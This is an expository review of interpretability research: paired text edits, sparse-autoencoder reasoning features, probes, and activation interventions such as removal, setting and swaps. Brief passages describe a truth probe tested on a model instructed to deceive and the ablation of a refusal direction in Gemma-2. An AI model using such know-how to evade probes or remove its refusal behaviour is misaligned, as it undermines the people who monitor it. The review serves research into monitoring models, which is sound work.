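### Why pairs need fewer texts

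A feature's activity varies between texts for many reasons, such as topic and length, and this variation adds noise when researchers compare two groups of unrelated texts. Two versions of the same text are alike in most of these ways, so the effects of these properties largely cancel when researchers subtract the feature's activity on one version from its activity on the other.

If a feature's activity has standard deviation σ, the difference between the averages of two separate groups of n texts has a standard error of σ√(2/n). With n pairs, each made of two versions of the same text, the standard error is σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n), where ρ is the correlation between the activity on the two versions. If σ = 10 and n = 100, the standard error is 1.41 for separate groups and 0.45 for pairs with ρ = 0.9. An effect of 2 would be hard to tell from chance with the separate groups but obvious with the pairs.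 The separate groups would need 1,000 texts each to match the precision of 100 pairs.

Separate groups of texts can also differ systematically, and collecting more texts doesn't fix that. When each text is paired with an edited copy, the only systematic differences are those the edit introduces.

The choice of texts still matters, because most sparse-autoencoder features have an activity of exactly zero on most texts, and deleting a word can't lower it further. Researchers therefore have to delete words from texts that activate the feature and add words to texts that don't.

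Such edits became popular in language research around 2020. Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton had people edit film reviews just enough to reverse the sentiment, and called the result counterfactually augmented data. Matt Gardner and colleagues had experts make small changes to test examples, usually ones that changed the correct answer, and called these contrast sets. Models that did well on the original examples often did considerably worse on the edited ones.

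### Changing the gender of a Spanish noun

In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) studied activations by editing real Spanish sentences. Their program changes a noun's grammatical gender or number, then adjusts the words that must agree with it. For example, "El programador talentoso escribió el código" (the talented programmer wrote the code) becomes "La programadora talentosa escribió el código". The program changes gender only for nouns that refer to people or animals, because a noun like "puente" (bridge) has just one gender.

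They estimated the effect of gender on the activations in two ways. The naive estimate is the average activation for masculine nouns minus the average for feminine nouns, using only the original sentences. It also includes the effects of other differences between those sentences, such as subject matter. The paired estimate is the average difference in activation between the masculine and feminine versions of each sentence. In the language model BERT, paired estimates from two different collections of text pointed in similar directions, and the naive estimates were less similar to them.

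To test each estimate on individual sentences, Amini and colleagues hid a word and had a second model, RoBERTa, predict it. They added the estimated effect to the activation for the original sentence and compared the resulting predictions with those for the edited sentence. When the hidden word was an article or a similar word, the paired estimate for gender removed 86% of the average difference between the two sets of predictions, and the naive estimate removed 78%. For number, the naive estimate removed slightly more (72% against 70%). The pattern was the same when the hidden word was a noun or an adjective. Perhaps singular and plural nouns appear in fairly similar sentences, so there was little correlation for the pairs to remove.

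Probes trained on the original sentences predicted the noun's gender with over 90% accuracy from an activation summarising the whole sentence. When the test set also included the edited sentences, accuracy fell to about 60%. Amini and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes rely on spurious correlations, such as those with the noun's context. This is probably right, but part of the drop comes from the gender imbalance in the original test set. The noun was masculine in 107 of those 128 sentences, so a probe that always answered "masculine" would score 84% on them, and 50% once every sentence appeared in both genders.

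Earlier studies had often used templates, which are fixed sentences with a slot for the word that changes. A template gives researchers close control over the edit but covers only a narrow range of sentences. Amini and colleagues estimated the effect of gender from 2,740 template pairs, and the result had little in common with their estimate from natural sentences. They attribute the difference to the templates' narrow range, but translation may also have contributed. They machine-translated the templates from English and added "handsome" or "pretty" to force the right gender, so the two versions of a sentence may also differ in the meaning of an adjective.

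Natural sentences are more varied but harder to edit correctly. A native speaker checked 100 of the edited sentences and accepted 73. Some edits are grammatical but describe unlikely events, such as a man giving birth to six babies. Part of the change in activations may then reflect the odd content rather than gender.

### Inserting words into text without reasoning

Several studies have looked for features that represent reasoning by comparing step-by-step solutions with other text. But the solutions also differ in wording, and often contain words like "wait" and "let". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested the features that such comparisons select. Their 22 configurations covered six language models, several layers and two collections of reasoning text, one of hard maths problems and one of general questions.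 The text without reasoning came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text.

They cut every text to 64 tokens and scored each feature by its highest activity on any token. They then compared the scores on the two kinds of text using Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. In each configuration, they took the 100 features with the largest d as candidates. The candidates' average d was between 0.68 and 1.04 in the 14 main configurations.

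For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens in the reasoning text that activated it most, and inserted a few of them into 500 texts from the Pile. Some of their eight methods put three tokens at the start of the text, scattered them through it or replaced random words with them. Others inserted short phrases or kept the words that usually come before the token. The researchers classed each feature by the method that raised its activity most. The table gives the classes and the share of candidates in each, across the 14 main configurations.

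| Class | Cohen's d after insertion | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | At least 0.8 | 23% to 66% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6% to 16% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 14% to 25% |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not significant | 10% to 55% |

Between 45% and 90% of the candidates fell into one of the first three classes. These include both small and large effects, in proportions that vary a lot between models. In Gemma-2-2B, 43% of the candidates from the general questions responded to insertion, but only 1% had a d of at least 0.8.

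### What a response to a word leaves open

Taking the best of eight methods gives every feature eight chances to respond. Chance alone would inflate the result only slightly, because with 500 texts in each condition the standard error of d is about 0.06. The bigger problem is that the insertion itself can change a feature's activation, whichever words are inserted. Ma and colleagues report which method worked best for only one configuration, where putting the tokens at the start worked best for 69.7% of the features. Language models often compute unusual activations at the first few positions, and three stray words at the start of a text are also unusual. All eight methods insert words associated with the feature, so inserting random words in the same places would show how much of the response comes from the insertion itself.

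Scoring a text by its most active token also favours features that respond to single words. Suppose a 64-token piece of reasoning contains the word "wait" once. One feature has an activity of 10 on "wait" and zero elsewhere, while another has an activity of 3 on every token. The first feature scores higher by maximum activity (10 against 3) but lower by average activity (0.16 against 3). Using the maximum therefore affects both which features become candidates and how strongly they seem to respond. Adding a word to a text can easily raise the maximum but will rarely lower it.

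A feature that responds strongly to a word may also respond to reasoning. In the score equation αa + βb + γab + c, let a be +1 if the text contains reasoning and −1 if it doesn't, and let b be +1 if the text contains the word and −1 if it doesn't. Adding the word to a text without reasoning changes the feature's activity by 2β − 2γ. This change doesn't depend on α, the weight of reasoning, so the edit can't be used to measure it. If α = 3, β = 2 and γ = 0, the feature responds more strongly to reasoning than to the word, but adding the word still raises its activity by 4. The feature would count as token-driven if that increase were large compared with the usual variation between texts.

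To measure the effect of reasoning, researchers would have to add or remove the reasoning while keeping the word. A weaker alternative is to compare the response to insertion with the response to real reasoning. Ma and colleagues did this in one configuration, which had the fewest token-driven features of the 14 main configurations. Insertion raised the mean activity from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text, and they describe the two as at parity. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text. A few very active features can dominate the mean, so the inserted words probably account for well under the whole response of a typical feature.

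### Counterexamples written by a language model

Ma and colleagues then tested the context-dependent features, up to 20 in each configuration. They gave the language model Gemini 3 Pro the tokens and texts that most activated each feature and asked what the feature might detect. In each round, Gemini wrote five texts that contained no reasoning but were meant to activate the feature. It also paraphrased five reasoning texts, aiming to keep their content without activating the feature.

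A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if the feature's activity exceeded half its maximum on the original reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activity stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search stopped after three of each, or after ten rounds. Gemini then judged whether the feature tracked reasoning, and it rejected all 248 features tested in the main configurations and all those tested in the other configurations.

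Some of the counterexamples are convincing. One feature in Gemma-3-4B responded to "First, I need to" at the start of a plan for answering a question, but it also responded strongly to a text about removing the core of an apple. Another responded to first-person planning in arithmetic problems, but stopped responding when the solution to a problem about erasers was paraphrased without the word "I".

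Other counterexamples change more than the wording. One text that supposedly contains no reasoning describes working out which board goes at the bottom of a bookshelf, which seems to me a simple case of planning. One "paraphrase" of a reasoning text only states that background information helps AI systems interpret ambiguous questions. A feature that tracked reasoning perfectly could be active on the bookshelf text and inactive on the paraphrase. People who don't know whether the feature was active on a text could check whether it contains reasoning.

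The standard for passing is also very strict. Gemini could write 50 paraphrases over ten rounds, so a feature could stay active on 47 of them and still fail. But of the 153 features for which Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds, 75% failed within two, which means Gemini succeeded in at least three of at most ten attempts of each kind. These success rates don't show how often a feature would be wrong on ordinary text, because Gemini was looking for texts on which the feature would be wrong. It would help to run the same procedure on features with an uncontroversial meaning, such as one for French text. If those failed too, the result would be weaker evidence about reasoning in particular.

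Ma and colleagues define a genuine reasoning feature as one that is active on reasoning, inactive on other text containing the same phrases, and stable when the reasoning is reworded. They acknowledge that their results don't rule out features that mix wording with reasoning, or reasoning that is spread over many features. Their evidence counts against labelling one of these features "reasoning", but it doesn't show that the model or the whole set of features lacks the information.

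### Why a stable word survives a sparsity penalty

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why a sparse autoencoder might represent a recurring word better than the reasoning around it. Suppose an activation during reasoning is

h = pv₁ + qg,

where v₁ is the direction for a word that recurs in all reasoning, and p is its strength. The rest of the reasoning, qg, differs from one text to the next. Its coordinates along k − 1 other directions are independent and normally distributed, each with mean zero and variance q²/(k − 1).

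The autoencoder describes h by a list of feature activities z, chosen to minimise

‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The columns of W are the k directions, which are all at right angles to each other. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute activities. One coordinate of size 1 adds a tenth as much to the penalty as 100 coordinates of size 0.1, although both contribute the same squared length to h.

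The best solution shrinks every coordinate by λ/2 and sets those smaller than λ/2 to zero. The word's coordinate falls from p to p − λ/2. For the varied part, the theorem says that the expected squared length of what remains is at most

q²√(2/π) · e^(−u²/2)/u, where u = λ√(k − 1)/(2q).

If p = q = 1, λ = 0.5 and there are 100 varied directions, then u = 2.5 and at most 1.4% of the varied part's squared length remains. The word's coordinate falls from 1 to 0.75, so it keeps 56% of its squared length. Spreading the same variation over more directions increases the loss.

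The theorem favours any stable component, whether or not it is a word. If all reasoning shared an abstract component, such as a direction for "working towards an answer", that component would survive the penalty just as the word does. The model excludes such a component by assuming that everything except the word averages to zero. It also fixes the directions in advance, whereas a real autoencoder learns them. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, which seems the right way to read it.

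### Reasoning without its usual words

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Token Scale*) tested whether features respond differently when a sparse autoencoder learns from longer stretches of text. They averaged Qwen3.5-9B's activations over passages of 32 to 512 tokens and trained autoencoders on the averages. For comparison, they trained two more on single-token activations from the same data.

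A language model wrote test passages for five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking (revising an earlier choice after meeting an obstacle). For each of 100 passages per kind, it then wrote two new passages on the same topic. One kept the kind of reasoning but avoided the usual words, and the other kept some of those words without the reasoning. For each autoencoder, Wang and colleagues had already chosen one feature per kind of reasoning, with a threshold that flagged at most 5% of ordinary texts.

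The backtracking feature of one passage-level autoencoder detected 66% of the backtracking passages that lacked the usual words. The features of both token-level autoencoders detected under 5%, no more than the permitted false-alarm rate. A single feature can therefore respond to backtracking, or to something closely related to it, when those words are absent. Ma and colleagues' negative result may apply mainly to autoencoders trained on single tokens.

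However, the comparison favours the passage-level autoencoders. The words that the language model had to avoid or keep included some that activated the token-level features. Wang and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that someone searching for examples of reasoning would want to find those without such words. But they didn't do the same with the words that most activate the passage-level features, so the test was easier for those features.

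The average results are also less impressive than the figure for backtracking. Wang and colleagues average the share of passages detected when the usual words are absent and the share correctly rejected when only those words are present. The token-level autoencoders scored 46.6% and 25.9%, and three of the passage-level variants scored between 59.2% and 64.0%. A feature that was never active would score 50%, because it would detect nothing and reject everything.

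Part of the difference comes from how they scored texts. Like Ma and colleagues, they used a token-level feature's highest activity on any token. In a further check, they averaged the activity over 128 tokens before taking the maximum, and reset the thresholds to match. One token-level feature then correctly rejected 24 percentage points more of the passages that had the words without backtracking, but detected 31 points fewer of the original backtracking passages. Averaging therefore made the feature less sensitive to both kinds of passage.

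Variables other than wording can also correlate with reasoning. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on 1,000 solutions that earned a high reward in training and 1,000 that earned a low one. Some of its features separated the two groups, but 99% of the high-reward solutions had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. A classifier given only the solution's length, whether it had a boxed answer and whether its reasoning section was closed distinguished the groups with an AUROC of 0.70.

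Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly reflect whether a solution is complete. This may be too strong, because a classifier reached 0.84 with the full text and 0.83 without the words that mark the answer and structure. Deleting the boxed answer from a good solution, or adding one to a bad solution, would directly measure how much each feature depends on the boxed answer.

### When an edit changes more than intended

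Language models are convenient editors, but they often make changes that nobody asked for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, wanted to measure how properties such as sentiment affect the scores given by reward models, which rate the quality of a language model's answers. They found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever else they had asked it to change, so they rewrote every text twice to address the problem.

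Suppose positive sentiment adds 2 to a score and correct spelling adds 1. A negative review with typos scores 0. Rewriting it to be positive also corrects the typos, so the rewrite scores 3 and the effect of sentiment appears to be 3. Rewriting the positive version to be negative again gives a score of 1, because the spelling stays correct. The two rewrites differ by 2, which is the true effect of sentiment.

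Reber and colleagues prove that this works on average under two assumptions. The unintended changes must be the same in both directions, and their effect must add to the effect of the intended change. If the model always lengthens a text to make it positive and shortens it to make it negative, the first assumption fails and rewriting twice doesn't cancel the effect of length. The second assumption is doubtful for sparse-autoencoder features, whose activity is zero below a threshold. Correcting the spelling might raise a feature's activity in a text that already activates it and have no effect in one that doesn't.

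Researchers can also measure how much else an edit changes. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has a language model rewrite texts to remove one feature at a time. It reports how much that feature's activity falls and how much all the other active features change. If many others change, the rewrite has probably altered more than the intended property.

When researchers suspect that a side effect of an edit caused the result, they can make another edit that has only that effect. For instance, if removing the reasoning from a text also shortens it, they can shorten other texts by the same amount but keep the reasoning. If the feature's activity then stays the same, the change in length can't explain the original result.

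In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) applied a similar check to probes for emotion. Most earlier studies had used texts with words like "devastated", so their probes could have been detecting those words rather than emotion. Keeman wrote 96 short scenes that suggest an emotion without naming it, such as a table set for two beside a photograph and an urn. Probes separated these scenes from 96 neutral ones on the same topics with an AUROC of 1.000 in all six models. The emotional scenes might have been more elaborate than the neutral ones, so Keeman also tested neutral stories with similar sensory detail and sentence structure. These stories scored 0.04, compared with 0.999 for the emotional scenes.

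This is good evidence that the probes weren't detecting elaborate writing. They could still be responding partly to individual words, because "urn" strongly suggests grief even though it isn't an emotion word. Putting the same objects in a neutral scene, such as an urn on a shelf in a pottery shop, would test this.

Changing only a single number makes side effects even less likely. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studied directions in the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions such as fear and calm. In one test, a user reports having taken Tylenol for back pain, and only the number of milligrams changes, from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The activations along the emotion directions varied with the dose, and Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that these directions track the meaning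 of the prompt instead of its wording.

The dose is dangerous because the number is large, so a direction that responded to large numbers rather than to danger would still vary with the dose. Putting the same numbers into a sentence where they are harmless, such as one about how many metres someone has walked, would separate danger from size.

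## Changing one variable inside the network

Changing even a single number in the input can change every activation the network computes afterwards. An intervention tests whether the network uses a variable by changing an activation directly, usually at one layer and one position, while keeping the input the same.

### Removing, setting and swapping

Suppose a language model represents whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural along a direction v of length 1. The component of an activation h along this direction is p = v·h. It averages −2 for singular subjects and 2 for plural ones, and for one particular singular sentence it is −1.7. Researchers can change it in three ways:

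- Removal subtracts the component, giving h − pv. The new component is 0, halfway between singular and plural.
- Setting moves the component to a value t that is typical of the other class, giving h + (t − p)v. With t = 2, the activation now looks plural.
- Swapping copies the component p′ from the activation for a second input, giving h + (p′ − p)v. If the second sentence has a plural subject and a component of 2.4, the altered activation has 2.4 too.

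All three leave the part of the activation orthogonal to v unchanged. If a variable occupies several directions, researchers can change all of them at once.

Removing the component sets it to 0, which may not be neutral between singular and plural. If the component averaged 1 for singular subjects and 5 for plural ones, removing it would make the activation look more singular than that of the average sentence with a singular subject.

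### Moving Paris to Japan

A city's country, continent and language are strongly correlated. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether swaps can change such attributes one at a time in Llama-2-7B. For example, the goal might be to make the model place Paris in Japan while still placing it in Europe and giving its language as French.

The researchers run the model on a sentence such as "Tokyo is a large city" and record the activation at the last token of "Tokyo". They then run it on a prompt that asks which country Paris is in. At the last token of "Paris", they replace the part of the activation that supposedly holds the country with the same part of Tokyo's activation. If the swap works, the model answers "Japan". They repeat the swap on prompts that ask for Paris's continent and language, where the answers should still be "Europe" and "French".

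This gives two scores. The intended effect is the share of country prompts on which the answer changes to the second city's country. Isolation is the share of prompts about each other attribute on which the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes. If the answer changes to the second city's country on 70% of country prompts, and stays the same on 60% of continent prompts and 40% of language prompts, the intended effect is 70% and isolation is 50%.

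The benchmark averages the two scores, so an intervention that did nothing would get about 50%, because it would have no effect but perfect isolation. The table gives averages over cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

| How the method finds the part to swap | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features that predict the attribute | 48.6% | 46.8% |
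| Linear probe for the attribute | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Directions trained for the intended effect | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Directions trained for the effect and isolation | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Swapping what a probe or a sparse autoencoder found was therefore no better, on average, than doing nothing. The last two rows use distributed alignment search (DAS), which starts with random directions, swaps along them, and adjusts them until the model gives the answer that a successful swap should produce. When the directions were trained only for the intended effect, swapping along those for a city's continent also changed its time zone 62% of the time. Training them for isolation as well greatly reduced such side effects.

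Country and language were hard to separate with all five supervised methods, whereas language and continent could be separated. Huang and colleagues take this as information about how the model organises its knowledge. But the swapped part may contain the language as well as the country, or the model may work out the language from the country in a later layer. In the second case, even a perfect swap of the country would change the language.

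*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for several such methods, reused the country, continent and language tests on newer models. The intervention should change the answer for half of the prompts and leave it unchanged for the other half, so doing nothing would again score about 50%. At the best layer of Gemma-2-2B, DAS scored 85% for continent, 70% for language and 67% for country. In the same order, sparse-autoencoder features scored 72%, 59% and 56%, and selected individual neurons did about as well or better, with 71%, 58% and 65%. Results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar.

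*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on this benchmark, attributes substantial improvements to nonlinear methods. Some variables may therefore not lie along fixed directions. But a more flexible method can also force the intended answer in more ways, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that the method better describes what the network normally does.

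### Why removal fails when variables are correlated

A seemingly simpler way to test whether a profession classifier relies on gender is to remove gender from its activations and check whether it gets worse. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows why this test can fail if researchers find the gender direction with a probe.

Suppose each activation has two coordinates, the first for gender and the second for profession. Most people in the data are at (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and a few are at (3, −1) or (−3, 1). The sign of the first coordinate always gives the right gender, so a probe does not need the second. But many linear classifiers, given enough training, approach the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. A probe that uses only the gender coordinate has a margin of 1, the distance from its boundary to the nearest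 points. A probe that weights both coordinates equally is also 100% accurate but has a margin of √2, or about 1.41, so training favors it.

Removing this probe's direction moves (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to (0, 0), which erases profession along with gender. It moves (3, −1) to (2, −2) and (−3, 1) to (−2, 2), so gender is still easy to read for people whose gender and profession conflict. A classifier that used only the profession coordinate would now have to guess for most people, and researchers who saw its accuracy fall would wrongly conclude that it had used gender. A common method repeats the removal with a new probe each time, and in this example the second round would move everyone to (0, 0).

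Kumar and colleagues prove that the probe uses the task's coordinates whenever those coordinates also predict the concept on the points nearest the boundary. In experiments on four datasets, removing the concept destroyed more information about the task as the correlation rose, until the task classifier performed no better than chance. Even when a classifier did not initially use the concept, removing the concept either made the classifier depend on it or lowered the classifier's accuracy.

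Balanced data can prevent the problem in the two-coordinate example. If the training data also included people at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), tilting the boundary would no longer widen the margin. But in a real network the two directions may still overlap, and removing one would then also remove part of the other.

### Setting a variable instead of removing it

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compares removing a variable with setting it to a chosen value in BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words. In a sentence like "the boy with the keys locks the door", the verb has to agree with "boy", not "keys". The intervention should change the subject's grammatical number in the model's representation without changing that of the noun nearer the verb.

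To check the altered activations, the researchers trained separate probes on sentences in which the grammatical numbers of the subject and the other noun were uncorrelated. Completeness measures how close the probe's reading of the subject's number is to the intended result, which is the opposite number if the intervention set the number and 50–50 if it removed it. Selectivity measures how little the reading of the other noun's number changes. These scores resemble the intended effect and isolation, but they come from probes rather than from the model's answers.

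The two methods used the same classifiers, trained on sentences with their natural correlations. In the final layer, setting had a completeness of 1.00 and a selectivity of 0.72. Removal was slightly more selective, at 0.78, but its completeness was 0.33. The harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, which Canby and colleagues call reliability, was 0.83 for setting and 0.46 for removal.

Their explanation is that setting a variable, unlike removing it, has a natural counterpart in language. Changing "boy" to "boys" makes the subject plural, but no English sentence has a subject with its number removed. The probes that check the result were therefore not trained on anything like an activation without number. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the comparison. A probe trained to choose between singular and plural might confidently classify an unfamiliar activation even when no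 information about number remains. Some of the low completeness may therefore come from the checking probe instead of the removal.

Setting the subject's number also had the larger effect on the model. BERT normally chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time, but at most strengths, setting made nearly all of its choices wrong. However, this test was in the final layer, where the activation goes straight to the part of BERT that chooses the word, so changing the subject's number there may be almost the same as changing the verb directly. In layers 1 to 9, nonlinear methods of setting were more reliable than the linear one.

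### Features that look separate but change several concepts

In December 2025, *From Isolation to Entanglement* tested whether changing a feature that predicts only one concept changes only that concept, as researchers often assume. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on generated sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They controlled how strongly two values, such as positive sentiment and science, were correlated in the training data.

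The features seemed well separated by the usual measures. Most predicted a single concept, although each concept was typically spread over about ten features. The researchers then picked the feature that correlated best with each concept and set it to five times its highest activity in the training data. They used probes on the model's final layer to measure how far this moved the log-odds of every concept.

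Selectivity here is the change in the intended concept divided by the total change in unrelated ones. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the kind of autoencoder and the correlation. At 0.25, the unrelated changes add up to four times the intended one. Each feature could affect seven to nine unrelated values, so each would move about half as far as the intended value on average.

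The correlation in the training data doesn't seem to be the main cause. When it rose from 0.1 to 0.9, selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53 for one kind of autoencoder in the small model Pythia-70M, but rose from 0.45 to 0.67 for the same kind in Gemma-2-2B. Changing two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the features didn't interfere with each other, and each affected several concepts by itself.

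Five times the highest normal activity is an extreme setting, though, and the final-layer probes may be less specific there than on ordinary activations, where they predicted only their own concepts. Counting the changes in generated text would show how much the side effects matter in practice.

### What the probe reads and what drives the output

Interventions can also show whether the model uses the same information as a probe. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) replaced part of each layer with a sparse approximation to trace how individual features contribute to later results. They traced back from a probe's score to find one set of features, and from the model's next token to find another. The table shows the effects in Gemma-2-2B of removing features found in only one set or in both.

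| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Probe's set only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Token's set only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Both sets | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that representing a concept and producing a token rely on separable mechanisms. For toxicity, the second and third rows fit this well. But the feature sets were chosen for their contributions to the score or the token, so some of the contrast comes from the selection itself. The last row shows that the separation is incomplete, since removing the shared features lowered both scores the most and often changed the next token. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features specific to the truthfulness probe didn't lower the probe's score, so this case is no evidence of separation.

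The next token is also a narrow measure of behaviour. If a report quotes a toxic message and continues with "The platform", the next word may well be "removed" whether or not the model detects the toxicity, but the toxicity might still affect what the model writes a sentence later.

Tiwari and colleagues studied a truth probe in September 2026 and ranked features by how closely their directions matched the probe's weights. A feature can match closely but rarely be active, which partly explains why removing the probe-only features changed so few of the model's answers. When the researchers ranked features by both direction and activity, removing the top 16 flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% when they ranked by direction alone. The probe's score was therefore more closely related to the model's behaviour than the first ranking suggested.

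In a test on 800 statements with a model instructed to deceive, removing 16 features that were important for both the probe and the model changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The answers didn't become more accurate. These features evidently push the model towards saying "True" rather than towards being honest.

A 2026 forum post argues that researchers should routinely test whether removing a probe's direction changes the behaviour. Most studies only check that the direction detects the behaviour and that adding or subtracting it changes the behaviour's frequency. According to the post, passing these two checks shows that the direction is sufficient to influence the model, but not that the model needs it. In Gemma-2, a direction computed from the average activations for refusals and other answers passed both checks. Removing it made refusals 3 percentage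 points more common, when it should have made them rarer.

The post suggests that such a direction can mix the behaviour with a confounder such as formality or length. The author removed the direction along which activations varied most within each class, then recomputed the original direction. Removing the recomputed direction reduced refusals by 17 percentage points. This is a useful extra check, but calling it a test of necessity is too strong. The post acknowledges that later layers can restore the missing information, and removal would then have no effect even though the model normally uses the variable. A drop in the behaviour isn't conclusive either, because removal may also have erased something correlated with the variable.

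### Pathways that are normally inactive

Swaps avoid some of these problems, but *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a swap can produce exactly the intended output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

The paper's simplest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output. The hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit equals the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

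Suppose the input is 1 and researchers swap in part of the activation for an input of 5. The two activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). If they swap along the direction that combines the first two units equally, (1, 1, 0)/√2, the result is (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if they had changed the variable that the network uses. But the third unit is still 1. The swap turned part of the difference in the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, into activity in the second, which is normally 0.

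Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary", the name that appears only once. It does this partly by keeping track of whether that name came first or second. They used DAS to find a direction for this order among the 3,072 hidden units of one layer's MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately. They then measured how much a swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A score of 100% means that no preference was left on average.

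Swapping along this single direction reduced the preference by 46.7%, but swapping all 3,072 units increased it by 8%. It is odd that part of the activation has a large effect when the whole has almost none. The MLP's output has only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation can't affect the output. When the researchers removed the part of their direction that can't affect the output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%.

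Directions in the residual stream passed the same check. Swapping activations along one that DAS found there reduced the preference by 140.7%, so the model tended to prefer the wrong name. Removing the part of the direction that later weights map to zero still left a reduction of 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues therefore don't reject swaps in general, but they recommend checking whether the effect survives without the ineffective part and whether activations normally vary along the rest of the direction.

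Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the check also rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, everyone agrees that the third unit carries the signal. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and removing the part that can't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, a swap along this remainder moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, so even the third unit would count as an illusion under the check.

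That figure depends on the length of the remaining direction, which is less than 1. Rescaling this direction to length 1, as in the original method, moves the output to 5. The same happens with the suspicious direction, because in this network both directions leave a remainder pointing the same way. The three-unit network therefore can't be used to test whether the check works. Makelov and colleagues note that the difference between the two directions in this example depends on the choice of coordinates.

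Wu and colleagues also note that the swap in GPT-2's MLP made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time. They think this means the swap failed to find any relevant structure, since their own swaps in other tasks often succeed about 85% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of a network can share a signal, so a part can matter even if changing it alone doesn't change the answer. The low success rate doesn't explain why one direction had so much more effect than the whole activation. Two parts of the activation could have large effects that normally cancel, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in so many layers. Their case is stronger for MLP units than for the residual stream, where their own swaps succeeded.

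### Activations that no input produces

Another problem with the activation (3, 2, 1) is that the three-unit network never produces it. Removing a variable or setting it to a chosen value can easily create such activations. One argument for swapping is that each swapped-in value comes from a real input, so the network produces at least that value on its own. Both RAVEL and MIB use swaps for this reason.

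The argument applies fully only to swaps of whole activations. If researchers swap just the third unit, the one that carries the signal, they get (1, 0, 5). The network never produces this activation either, because its first and third units are always equal. So a swap that creates an activation the network never produces may still have used the right variable.

Some of this is unavoidable when variables are correlated. A city in Japan whose people speak French is a conflict input, and the swap is useful because ordinary cities don't have that combination. Researchers can still check that the change is small and the output still makes sense. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the shared features, for example, the activations lost 5.7% of their length on average, and the model still answered "True" or "False" every time. Such checks make general damage a less likely explanation, but they can't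 rule out an inactive pathway.

### Familiar mechanisms on unfamiliar inputs

If interventions find what a network uses, their results should help predict when it will fail. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* by predicting whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. They located the relevant variables on familiar inputs, then changed details that shouldn't matter, such as the language of the names or the wording of the prompt.

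Their main method takes the variable's value from a new input and swaps it into several inputs that the model had answered correctly. If the model computed the variable correctly for the new input, these swaps should produce the outputs that the known mechanism predicts. The more often they do, the more likely it is that the model's answer to the new input is right. For comparison, the researchers trained linear probes to separate correct answers from wrong ones.

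In the two-name task, the swaps had an AUROC of 0.999 on familiar inputs and 0.997 when the names were in another language. With the same change, a probe at the last token of the prompt fell from 0.822 to 0.607, and the same kind of probe at the location of the variable the model uses fell from 0.914 to 0.806. On reworded prompts, the last-token probe scored 0.444 and the other probe scored 0.665. Where a probe reads the activations can therefore affect its AUROC considerably, even if its training labels stay the same.

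Swapping gave the best predictions in eight of the ten settings with unfamiliar inputs. It did less well when the researchers knew only part of the mechanism. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, they knew only how the model tracks an answer's position. When they changed the symbols that label the options, swapping scored 0.765 and an ordinary probe scored 0.784.

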